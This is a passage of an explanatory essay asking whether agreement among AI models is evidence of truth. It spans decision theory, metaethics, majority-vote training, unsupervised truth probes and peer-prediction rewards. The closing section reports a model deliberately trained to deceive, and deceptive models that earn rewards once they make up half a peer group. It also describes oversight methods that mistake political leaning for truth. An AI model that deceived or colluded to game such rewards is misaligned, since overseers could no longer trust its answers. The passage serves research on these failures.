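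In the "Smoking" problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, counts against smoking because wanting to smoke is evidence of having the gene. Causal decision theory gives no reason to abstain. Models that take one box and also smoke follow neither theory in its simple form. Their answers do fit functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were settling what every copy or accurate prediction of its reasoning will do. This supports both choices because the predictor's forecast depends on the player's reasoning, while the gene does not.

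Scores on the attitude questions need careful interpretation. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model, discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that a program will produce an agent inclined towards causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but someone could say "no" without accepting causal decision theory.

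When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, another LessWrong post. At least three explanations could account for this agreement between models from rival companies.

The models might have noticed something that many philosophers have missed. The best reason to think so is the correlation with capability, since a model that understands the theories better should be more likely to notice a flaw in one. But more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more training of every kind, so the correlation can't show that understanding is what matters. Working out what a theory implies is also a different skill from choosing between theories, and philosophers who know both sides thoroughly still disagree.

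The models seem at least as likely to agree because they learned from the same literature. Functional decision theory is popular on LessWrong, where users typically favour taking one box, and models have probably been trained on a lot of that discussion. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than agreement between two people who had invented it separately. The theory may still be right, but the reason to think so would be the arguments for it, which anyone can examine.

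The third possibility is a shared training choice. The post about Kimi describes an experiment that tested whether training could change the view of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model played a game against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters scored each attempt by its average result against the other attempts in its group, then reinforced those with above-average scores.

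If a share c of the others cooperate, cooperating earns 2c − 1 points and defecting earns 2c. Defecting always earns one point more, so training pushes the model towards defecting, even though copies that all cooperate do better than copies that all defect. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and only 2 moved back.

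This experiment can't explain why models favour taking one box, because it pushed Kimi towards taking both. It shows that rewards in a simple game can change a model's answer to an abstract philosophical question without anyone giving it a new argument. The experimenters think companies are very unlikely to train on exactly this game, but they suspect that other training with several interacting models could have a similar but weaker effect. If several companies adopted such training, their models might all come to favour taking both boxes, and a panel of them would agree as much as before.

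The trained model's answer about the game against a copy, technically called a twin prisoner's dilemma, also depended on wording. It said yes 18 times out of 20 when asked "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" It never said yes in 20 attempts when asked "Does LessWrong recommend irrational behavior in the twin prisoner's dilemma?" Most of LessWrong recommends cooperating, so a model that thinks cooperation is irrational should answer yes to both. Its written reasoning suggests that naming the forum led the model to reason its way to the forum's view. An overseer who asked only one of these questions would have recorded strong agreement among the answers, but the wording would have determined which view they agreed on.

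## Could agreement on moral questions still be evidence of moral truth?

Newcomb's problem may have a right answer that nobody can yet demonstrate, and so may many moral questions. Suppose an overseer asks ten models trained on overlapping text whether it is wrong to eat meat, and all ten answer yes. Their agreement could be evidence that it is wrong if the question has a right answer and careful reasoning tends to find it. Philosophers have argued about both conditions for decades, mostly with people in mind, and their positions lead to quite different interpretations of the ten answers.

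### If there are moral facts to find

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against moral realism, which it defines as the belief that some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and judgements about right and wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Some conclude that nothing is really right or wrong, while others conclude that right and wrong depend on people's attitudes.

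For a moral realist, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has a correct answer, so the formula for unanimous panels applies. Ten independent models that agree have a 98% chance of being right if each is right 60% of the time on such questions, but only about a 2% chance if each is right 40% of the time. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without already knowing the correct answers to moral questions, so a realist needs some other reason to think that careful reasoners do better than chance.

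In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that people have a real reason to do something only if all fully rational beings would share the desires behind it, and that we can be fairly confident they would. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Sobel argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify either claim.

Smith's evidence for the second claim came from history. People once disagreed bitterly about workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and moral argument helped end many of those disagreements. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) quotes a passage in which Smith says the best explanation is that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can discover.

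Hassan lists Smith and Derek Parfit (*On What Matters*, 2011) among the many philosophers who think moral realism is false if deep moral disagreements would persist among rational, fully informed people. A realist who accepts this must expect such people to agree on most moral questions. Other realists do not accept it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) grants that some versions of realism don't require convergence, but on those versions agreement would be a less reliable guide to the moral facts.

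If Smith and Parfit are right about ideal reasoners, the ten models' agreement might be some evidence of moral truth. The models' training text includes centuries of argument about animals, and if such argument tends towards the truth, the models may have learned some of its conclusions. But because they learned from overlapping text, a realist should probably give their agreement little or no more weight than a single well-informed opinion.

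### Disagreement and its causes

The best-known argument from the other side starts with disagreement. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie observed that moral views vary enormously between societies and that moral disputes are unusually hard to settle. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, was monogamy. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, whereas a realist could say that one culture has seen a truth about marriage that another has missed. He concluded that the differences are "more readily explained by the hypothesis that they reflect ways of life", as quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*.

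Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thought they do so because their evidence is inadequate. Hassan adds that biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree on what kind of experiment would settle it. People arguing about the ethics of eating meat may use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but they don't agree on which of these should decide the matter.

Mackie was comparing explanations of moral disagreement, so a realist can answer him by offering a different one. Smith pointed out that people also agree on a great deal, and that many disputes come from poor reasoning or ignorance of ordinary facts. For example, two people may disagree about eating chicken because they disagree about how much hens suffer. If they still disagreed after settling that question, their dispute would need another explanation. Some people would surely still disagree even with good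 reasoning and the relevant facts, and Smith and Mackie differ largely over how many.

Mackie's explanation also covers agreement, since people who live in similar ways will tend to approve of similar things. On his view, the ten models' answers are evidence about the people who wrote their training text and the companies that trained them. The models condemn eating meat even though their training text comes from societies where most people eat it, possibly because people who write about the ethics of meat are more likely to object to it than people who simply eat it.

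### Agreement that argument did not produce

Even if moral views have grown more alike, the truth may not be the cause. Hassan collects what he calls arational causes of agreement, which work without anyone recognising a good argument. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements grew closer once they had to describe the movements to a group. Political interest can also change moral views. Adopting Christianity helped the Danes stay independent when the Germans threatened them in the tenth century. People may also value agreement for its own sake, just as a football team needs matching shirts but could choose red or blue. A moral rule that spread in that way would be a convention in David Lewis's sense.

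Michael Huemer, a realist whose 2016 work Hassan discusses at length, replies that such causes can't explain the overall pattern. Over centuries, opinion in almost every country has moved against slavery, torture and wars of conquest and in favour of democracy and votes for women. Huemer thinks it would be a large coincidence if so many separate causes pushed in the same direction. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually recognised this.

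Hassan answers that a single social cause could produce a broad trend. Friedrich Nietzsche, for example, thought that Europeans came to value equality because it protected the weak from the strong. If so, equality might keep spreading to new areas of life because it still protected the weak. Hassan doesn't defend Nietzsche's history, and says that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realist's argument. That seems too strong, because a merely possible explanation can still be much worse than the realist's. But the philosopher Shaun Nichols, whom Hassan quotes, complains that there are too many good explanations of how moral norms arose and too little historical evidence to choose between them.

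Huemer also argues that anti-realists can't both count disagreement as evidence against realism and refuse to count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan thinks they can. Under probability theory, Huemer is right that if disagreement is evidence against realism, agreement is evidence for it, but one effect can be much larger than the other. Suppose somebody thinks realism is 50% likely, and that moral views have a 90% chance of converging over time if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Seeing convergence raises the probability of realism to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Seeing no convergence lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. The more easily causes other than reasoning can produce agreement, the less convergence raises the probability of realism.

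A model answering in a fresh conversation has no group to conform to and no powerful neighbour to please, but the people who wrote its training text did, and the model may repeat views they adopted under pressure. Post-training adds another pressure when a developer rewards some moral answers and not others. Hassan limits his argument to ordinary people's moral views and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence. The ten models learned from both groups, and their answers don't show which group's views they are repeating.

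### Would people agree even if they were wrong?

In many cultures, people think they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. Street argues that natural selection explains much of this agreement. Ancestors who tended to care for their children left more descendants, and such tendencies later shaped what people consciously judged to be right. Her conclusion depends on this evolutionary history, which she presents as a likely outline rather than an established fact.

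A realist then has to say how natural selection is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, selection pushed people towards values that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were true, and it would take extraordinary luck for most of them to be true. The realist may reply that people have since corrected their values by reasoning. But this reasoning has to judge some values by others. If selection distorted all their values, Street argues, people are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

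The realist can instead claim that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, which Street calls the tracking account. She compares it with the adaptive link account, on which a judgement like "I should look after my child" spread because it led people to look after their children. This second account is simpler, since it doesn't need any moral truths. It is also clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is hard to see what would happen to one that failed to notice an independent moral truth. The adaptive link account also explains judgements that many people now reject. Favouring one's own group over outsiders could have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but a realist who thinks such favouritism is wrong can't explain it as the recognition of a truth.

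If Street is right, people would agree about their children whether or not there was an independent truth. She adds that the argument works for any influence on people's values, not just evolution, as long as the influence is extensive enough and the best explanation of it doesn't mention moral truth. Training seems to meet both conditions for models. Almost everything a model says about meat comes from its training, and a developer can explain its answer by pointing to the text and rewards used in training.

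The text also explains why models name Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, but people wrote that Harrisburg is the capital partly because it is. So whether the ten models' agreement is evidence of a moral truth depends on whether the wrongness of eating meat, if it is wrong, helps explain why people wrote that it was.

Street's evolutionary explanation fits objections to eating meat less obviously than it fits care for children, because refusing a good source of food doesn't seem to help anyone reproduce. In 1981, Peter Singer asked whether people had gradually extended their concern beyond their own group by historical accident or because reasoning leads that way. A realist could ask the same about concern for animals. Street could reply that people reached this concern by reasoning from older attitudes, such as sympathy for creatures in pain, which selection had already shaped.

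Realists have answered the main argument in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response is that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This response won't trouble Street much, since she says in a note that she thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief.

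Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist has an acceptable answer to the dilemma whether a particular normative claim is true or false. Suppose, for example, that pain really is bad for whoever feels it. Selection made animals dislike the sensations that come with injury, and it made people judge those sensations to be bad. That judgement would be true even though selection never favoured anyone for recognising its truth.

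This is a good defence of the belief that pain is bad, but it doesn't make agreement about pain evidence for that belief. If selection would have led people to believe it whether or not it was true, the number of people who believe it can't help anyone decide whether it is true.

### If agreement makes an answer right

Constructivism is the view that moral truths are the results of a suitable process of reasoning. Street counts it as a kind of anti-realism because the results depend on the attitudes people bring to the process. In the version she describes, people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they have one in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. People can still be mistaken on this view. For example, someone who thinks he may treat outsiders worse is wrong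 if he would give up that belief in reflective equilibrium.

Other constructivists look for what a group of suitable reasoners would agree on. For them, agreement is like the votes in an election, which determine the winner, rather than an opinion poll, which provides evidence of who will win. The important questions are then who has a vote and how to count the votes.

The ten models don't get a vote on a moral question unless somebody can explain why they should. Most constructivists would probably give votes to the people who have to live by the answer. The models could still be useful as an opinion poll if they were good at predicting what people would conclude after careful thought. Matching what people say now wouldn't show this, because people may change their minds as they think.

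Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* has a similar structure, since it defines what is desirable by what fully rational beings would all want. Smith now says that something is desirable only if every possible fully rational being would want it. If everyone on Earth happened to want only pleasure, that would not be enough, because beings elsewhere might want something else. He also now calls his attempt to show that rational beings would converge in what they want "a failure".

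To explain why it failed, Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each studies the other's arguments, rejects some of the premises and reaches a stable position. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up with a theory based on duties. Identifying the ideal reasoner requires knowing which premises were credible. Testing whether the premises lead to the truth about what is desirable would be circular, because ideal reasoners were supposed to define that truth. In 1994 Smith tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were right.

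Smith still believes in moral facts that hold for everyone. He now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent, a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. If the derivation works, its premises support the conclusion, and agreement from ten models would add little evidence.

A constructivist has to choose a procedure as well as a group of reasoners. Suppose Maya is undecided about eating meat, and the right answer for her is the one she would reach if she knew all the facts and had thought about them carefully. She could work in a slaughterhouse and then spend a year with hill farmers who depend on their sheep, or do the same things in the opposite order. Either way she would end up with the same information, but she might judge the second experience by standards she formed during the first, so the order could change her conclusion. She couldn't check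 which order gives the right answer, as she could check two ways of adding up a bill, because on this view there is no right answer apart from the procedure.

She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about meat. She might not know, for instance, how much weight to give what she felt in the slaughterhouse. She also can't just use the procedure her better-informed self would choose, because the two orders may produce better-informed selves who choose differently. It isn't enough for a procedure to leave her satisfied with it, since successful indoctrination would do the same.

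More information doesn't remove the difficulty, because a mind that knew every relevant fact might be so unlike Maya's that she would have little reason to accept its preferences as her own. A language model is better informed than Maya because it has read far more about meat than she ever could, but that doesn't make it a better version of her.

The choice of procedure matters less when many procedures give the same result. If nearly every plausible way of informing Maya left her opposed to hurting animals for entertainment, she could rely on that conclusion without deciding which way was best. The procedures are less likely to all give the same result about eating meat.

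### What would change the inference

The ten answers would be more informative if the models had learned from separate moral traditions. We would expect a model trained on Jain texts to condemn eating meat, because Jains have long rejected harm to animals. The result would be surprising only if models trained on traditions that permit eating meat condemned it too. A realist could take their agreement as stronger evidence of moral truth, since the models would be less likely to share mistakes. Mackie could no longer explain the agreement by a single way of life. Street would be less impressed, because people in every tradition share an evolutionary history. To a constructivist, the agreement would suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend on one starting point, which matters if people from all those traditions have a vote.

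Suppose instead that the models began by splitting five to five and agreed only after exchanging arguments. On Hassan's account, their agreement supports realism only if at least one side changed its view because it recognised a sound argument as sound. Otherwise the models may have converged as Sherif's subjects did. An overseer could read the exchange to see which argument changed the answers, and that argument would matter more than the number of models it persuaded. Street would ask where its premises came from. The shift to agreement would matter most to a constructivist who thinks that agreement reached through open argument makes an answer right, but only if models can take the place of the people whose agreement counts.

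The models might also agree on a view that most of their training text opposes, such as that eating meat is wrong. To a realist who starts out undecided, this could be stronger evidence than agreement with the text, as some invented figures show. If most of the text condemns eating meat, the probability that ten models all condemn it might be 0.95 if it is wrong and 0.90 if it isn't. Their agreement would then raise the realist's probability that eating meat is wrong from 50% to only 51%. If most of the text defends eating meat, the two probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.10, and the same agreement would raise the realist's probability from 50% to 75%.

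Those last two figures assume that the truth makes such a departure more likely, which Street denies. The realist would also have to rule out post-training as the cause, because a developer that taught its models to avoid harm could have produced the same answers without meaning to teach them anything about meat. A constructivist might even trust the models less as a guide to what people would conclude, since the models would have moved away from the views those people wrote down.

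## What happens when agreement is used to train or grade models on such questions?

Rewarding agreement during training changes models' answers, unlike measuring agreement between finished models. The models will therefore agree more afterwards, whether or not the question has a right answer.

### How a small lead becomes near-unanimity

Suppose a developer asks a model many times whether a £10 charge for driving into the city centre is fair. The model answers "yes" 40% of the time, "no" 30% and "it depends" 30%. The developer has no answer key, so each answer earns a reward in proportion to how many of the other answers match it. In the simplest version, training multiplies each answer's share by its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The reward is the share itself, so each share gets squared:

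New share of an answer = (its old share)² / (sum of all the squared old shares)

| Round | Yes | No | It depends | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 47% | 26% | 26% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 61% | 19% | 19% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.96 |

The ratio of "yes" to "no" starts at 4 to 3 and is squared each round, so it reaches about 100 to 1 by the fourth, even though nobody has supplied any information about the charge. If "no" had started with 40%, it would have ended with 98%.

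The sum in the formula is the agreement rate, which is also the average reward. So the developer sees the average reward rise from 0.34 to 0.96, as it might if the model were learning something.

This is an idealised model. Real training adjusts billions of parameters instead of three shares, estimates the shares from a handful of sampled answers, and often penalises the AI model for moving far from where it started. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys real methods. The one nearest to the idealised model rewards an answer with the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. Majority vote, which is more common, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest.

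Majority vote has the same result through a slightly different process. In the analysis by He and colleagues, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, a share of 40% grows to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four rounds. They prove that the share approaches 100% if the same answer stays in the lead and every round increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

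Training can penalise each minority answer more heavily as such answers get rarer. A popular training method called GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If answers are rewarded for matching the majority and a share v of them do, each of those gets an adjusted reward of √((1 − v)/v), and each dissenting answer gets −√(v/(1 − v)). These are 1 and −1 when the group is split evenly, but 0.33 and −3 at 90% agreement. *JURY-RL* (2026) gives this as a reason that majority voting is brittle. Dissenting answers to a maths problem are often mistakes, but on the road charge they may be the only ones that still take poorer drivers into account.

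As a remedy, *JURY-RL* uses votes to choose a candidate answer and a separate verifier to check it. This can work for mathematics, but no verifier can prove that the charge is fair.

### What experiments with majority votes found

He and colleagues used majority vote to train a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a large set of maths problems. At first its accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose at least as fast as when they trained with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Better settings delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

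They also trained the model on 25 single problems, using a reward for confident answers instead of votes. In 22 of the 25, training made the model more certain of its main answer without changing whether that answer was right. So the early gains in mathematics seem to depend on the model already leaning towards the right answers. A question like the road charge has no single right answer, so the developer would have no accuracy to measure and would see only the reward rising.

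The theorem's assumption that one answer stays in the lead can fail, because a small sample of answers can put the runner-up ahead by chance. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this with three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options. When two options start close together, the first few groups of samples largely settle which one wins. In one illustrative simulation, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. After that early stage, the result is very hard to reverse. The researchers counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%, and none of the 1,792 decided questions they kept training on changed its leading answer.

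The runner-up can also win because of how the model's parameters link the options, rather than because of votes for it. All the options depend on the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one changes the others too. Lowering the probability of the trailing options also lowers that of whichever leading option is more closely linked to them. In the road charge example, "yes" could lose to "no" because "yes" is more closely linked to "it depends".

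Which answer wins also depends on the other questions in the training set. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model trained on majority votes gives the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this collapse is inevitable in its model of plain majority voting.

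These questions all had answer keys, but the training never used them, so the same competition between answers should occur on questions that have no key. Two developers could start with the same model, train it in the same way on the road charge question, and end up with one model that almost always says "yes" and another that almost always says "no". Either model would appear to have a firm view. If the question were factual, at least one model would have reached a wrong answer by chance. Because this question has no single right answer, sampling noise may have settled something that people would have wanted to decide themselves.

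Majority votes may well be safer than this suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the votes have a shared component across a whole batch of questions. If the errors on different questions push the model in different directions, they largely cancel out, and the model still learns what it would have learned from verified answers. But models do share leanings on questions of value, such as the tendency to judge behaviour acceptable in dilemmas that divide people, and a leaning that recurs across the batch would not cancel out.

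### Looking for truth inside one model

Developers have also tried to use another form of agreement, consistency within a single model, in place of an answer key. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which aimed to find what a model internally represents as true, even if its output differs.

The method takes a question and makes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". While processing each version, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, which is a small formula fitted to these numbers, turns them into a probability that the version is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The training process looks for a probe that makes this quantity as small as possible:

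(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The probe's score has two parts. The first is zero when the probabilities it gives to a statement and its denial add up to 1, as they should. The second is zero when it gives one of them a probability of zero. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would score zero on both, and the method doesn't need to be given correct answers. On a range of ten datasets, it did better than asking the model directly.

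A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions passes the same test. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions a bird, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the probe would get a perfect score by detecting only whether a question mentions a bird.

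The proof shows that a perfect score is no evidence of truth. It doesn't show that training will find the bird probe, because that also depends on how prominently the model's activations represent birds. In experiments, though, training did produce probes that tracked irrelevant features. When a prompt described a character's opinion, for example, the probe could pick up whether a statement agreed with that character. For claims about how society should be run, a probe that detected whether a claim sounds left-wing would pass the test as easily as one that detected moral truth.

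Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a more ambitious method called internal coherence maximisation. The model labels a whole set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

Score = α × mutual predictability − number of logical inconsistencies

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as "this calculation is correct". Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so the second part of the score penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one sum. α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps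 changes that raise the score. It occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck early.

The method matched training with correct labels on a set of common misconceptions and on checking school maths. It was about 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used it to build a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. That assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

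One of the successes concerns a partly normative question. The task in the Alpaca dataset is to say which of two responses is "more helpful and harmless", and the method beat training on labels from individual people. The test counted the majority vote of four human raters as the correct answer, so the method had become good at predicting what most raters prefer. This is useful to a company building an assistant, but there was no ground truth to check the raters against.

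The researchers then designed a task to make the method fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The method did no better than random guessing, because it relies on an idea of quality that is already salient to the model, and this one wasn't. The preference isn't a mistake, and coherent labels based on a more familiar idea of good poetry would not have shown that it was.

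### Political claims in place of facts

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what such methods find when something is more salient than truth. It compares probes such as contrast-consistent search with several ways of prompting a model. It also includes methods that learn from easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what they learn carries over to harder questions. In place of internal coherence maximisation, it uses a method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples and then uses its own labels as a guide for labelling again. Earlier work had found the two methods' labels about equally accurate.

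One dataset contained statements by politicians and others, each with a label for factual correctness and a separate label for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated, so tracking one gave no information about the other. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes built from the main directions in which the activations vary.

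A weaker version of the problem appeared in mathematics. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

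Several methods could agree that a political statement is "true" because they have all detected which side it comes from. A fact-checker could expose this mistake if the statement is factual, but not if it is about what the law ought to be.

Another experiment included claims with no agreed right answer. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems with normative political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. Each method gave every solution and claim a truth score. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims somewhere in between.

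They measured success on the maths with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

To compare the method's confidence on the two kinds of claim, they used variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A method that sorts claims firmly into true and false produces widely spread scores. If M is the variance of the maths scores, P the variance of the political scores, and d the distance between the two averages, then:

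Relative confidence on maths = ½M / (½M + ½P + ¼d²)

If half the maths scores are 4 and half are −4, M is 16. If half the political scores are 1 and half are −1, P is 1. Both sets of scores average 0, and relative confidence is 8/8.5, or 94%. If the political scores are also 4 and −4, relative confidence falls to 50%, because the method's scores are as far from zero on gun rights as on arithmetic.

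Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no method that worked without labels for these claims reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the maths and political scores had the same average, 60% would mean that the maths scores spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. An overseer who trusted high-confidence answers and checked the rest would have accepted many political claims without checking them, along with the arithmetic.

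Relative confidence is harder to interpret when the averages differ. In the example, political scores of 7 and 9 would give a relative confidence of only 33%, even though the method had completely separated the political claims from the maths. Something similar happened with contrast-consistent search, which separated examples by their source dataset. The stand-in for internal coherence maximisation is a clearer case of overconfidence, because it did well on the maths but still gave political claims scores that were too decisive.

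Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe with labels that told it to give political claims a middle score, and they present its results as an example of good performance. The model's activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to separate the two kinds of claim when the labels distinguish them. That information might just be the difference in style between a maths solution and a political opinion, which is why the researchers call the mixture unrealistic. They also say that their selection of methods is not exhaustive, and they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. The experiment is better evidence that these methods fail to mark normative claims than that no such method could succeed.

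Combining methods helped only partly. One approach built an ensemble in which each new probe voted with or against the group, depending on whether it agreed with the group on most examples. This still relies on agreement, so it can't remove a political leaning that most of the probes share. Developers most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check against, and in those cases a method could keep reporting political leaning as truth without anyone noticing.

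### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them, is a more careful way to reward agreement. It rewards an answer for making other answers easier to predict, rather than for matching them.

A talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, introduces the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say 3, but the right answer is 4. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anybody will say 4. Knowing more helps a person predict those who know less. (The surprisingly popular rule, which favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, uses the same asymmetry.)

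In the version for language models by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a third model called the expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to look at. The second model earns the improvement:

Score = log₂(probability after seeing the answer) − log₂(probability before)

Suppose two models answer a set of moral questions. Each model's private answer is "yes" half the time, and their private answers match 80% of the time. If both report honestly, a matching answer scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, and a conflicting one scores log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, for an average of 0.28 bits. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. A model that reversed its answers while the other stayed honest would average −0.92 bits, so it does better by reporting honestly.

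The advantage of this method over majority vote is that it doesn't reward an answer just for being popular. If models answer "oak" 95% of the time and their choices are otherwise unrelated, the expert already expects "oak". Seeing one model's answer doesn't improve the expert's prediction of the next, so "oak" earns nothing.

But honest reporting is only one of several equilibria, or situations in which no model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Another is an uninformative equilibrium, in which every model always says "yes". The expert then predicts "yes" with certainty, and every score is zero. A single model that started answering thoughtfully would still score zero, because its answer couldn't make the others more predictable. In a third equilibrium, every model reverses its private answer, saying "no" when it favours "yes". The answers still match 80% of the time, and each model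 still scores 0.28 bits.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models start with the same expectations about the answers, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. Models therefore can't expect to score higher by all saying "yes" every time, but they could score just as well by all reversing every answer. A second theorem shows that the result holds approximately for models with different expectations, as long as the group is large and varied enough.

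Neither theorem requires a question to have a right answer. "Honest" means only that a model reports its own private answer, so in principle the result extends to questions of value. Peer prediction might reward a model for reporting its own conclusion about eating meat, but not for that conclusion being right. In the example above, the two models score 0.28 bits because their private views are related, and they would score the same if those views came from overlapping training text.

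All 37,079 questions in the experiments had correct answers, which the researchers used only for checking, so the experiments tested something closer to truth. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training it again with peer prediction rewards recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge model that rated the answers directly did worse.

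Results varied widely by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.66 across science and technical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, −0.56 in general knowledge, and 0.33 in other subjects. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' expectations differ less in technical subjects, based on a related pattern in how well the method resists deception. All of these test questions had answer keys, so even the humanities results don't directly measure how the method handles questions without right answers. Still, the method did poorly in the humanities, the area where a developer might most want to extend it to questions of interpretation and value.

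Shared behaviour is also a problem. In one test with four models, the method penalised deceptive models when they were a minority but rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. It did better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proposed defence against collusion is a large and diverse group of models, but in the talk Qiu and colleagues call their remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Similar training can give models from competing companies the same habits, so they can act together without conspiring.

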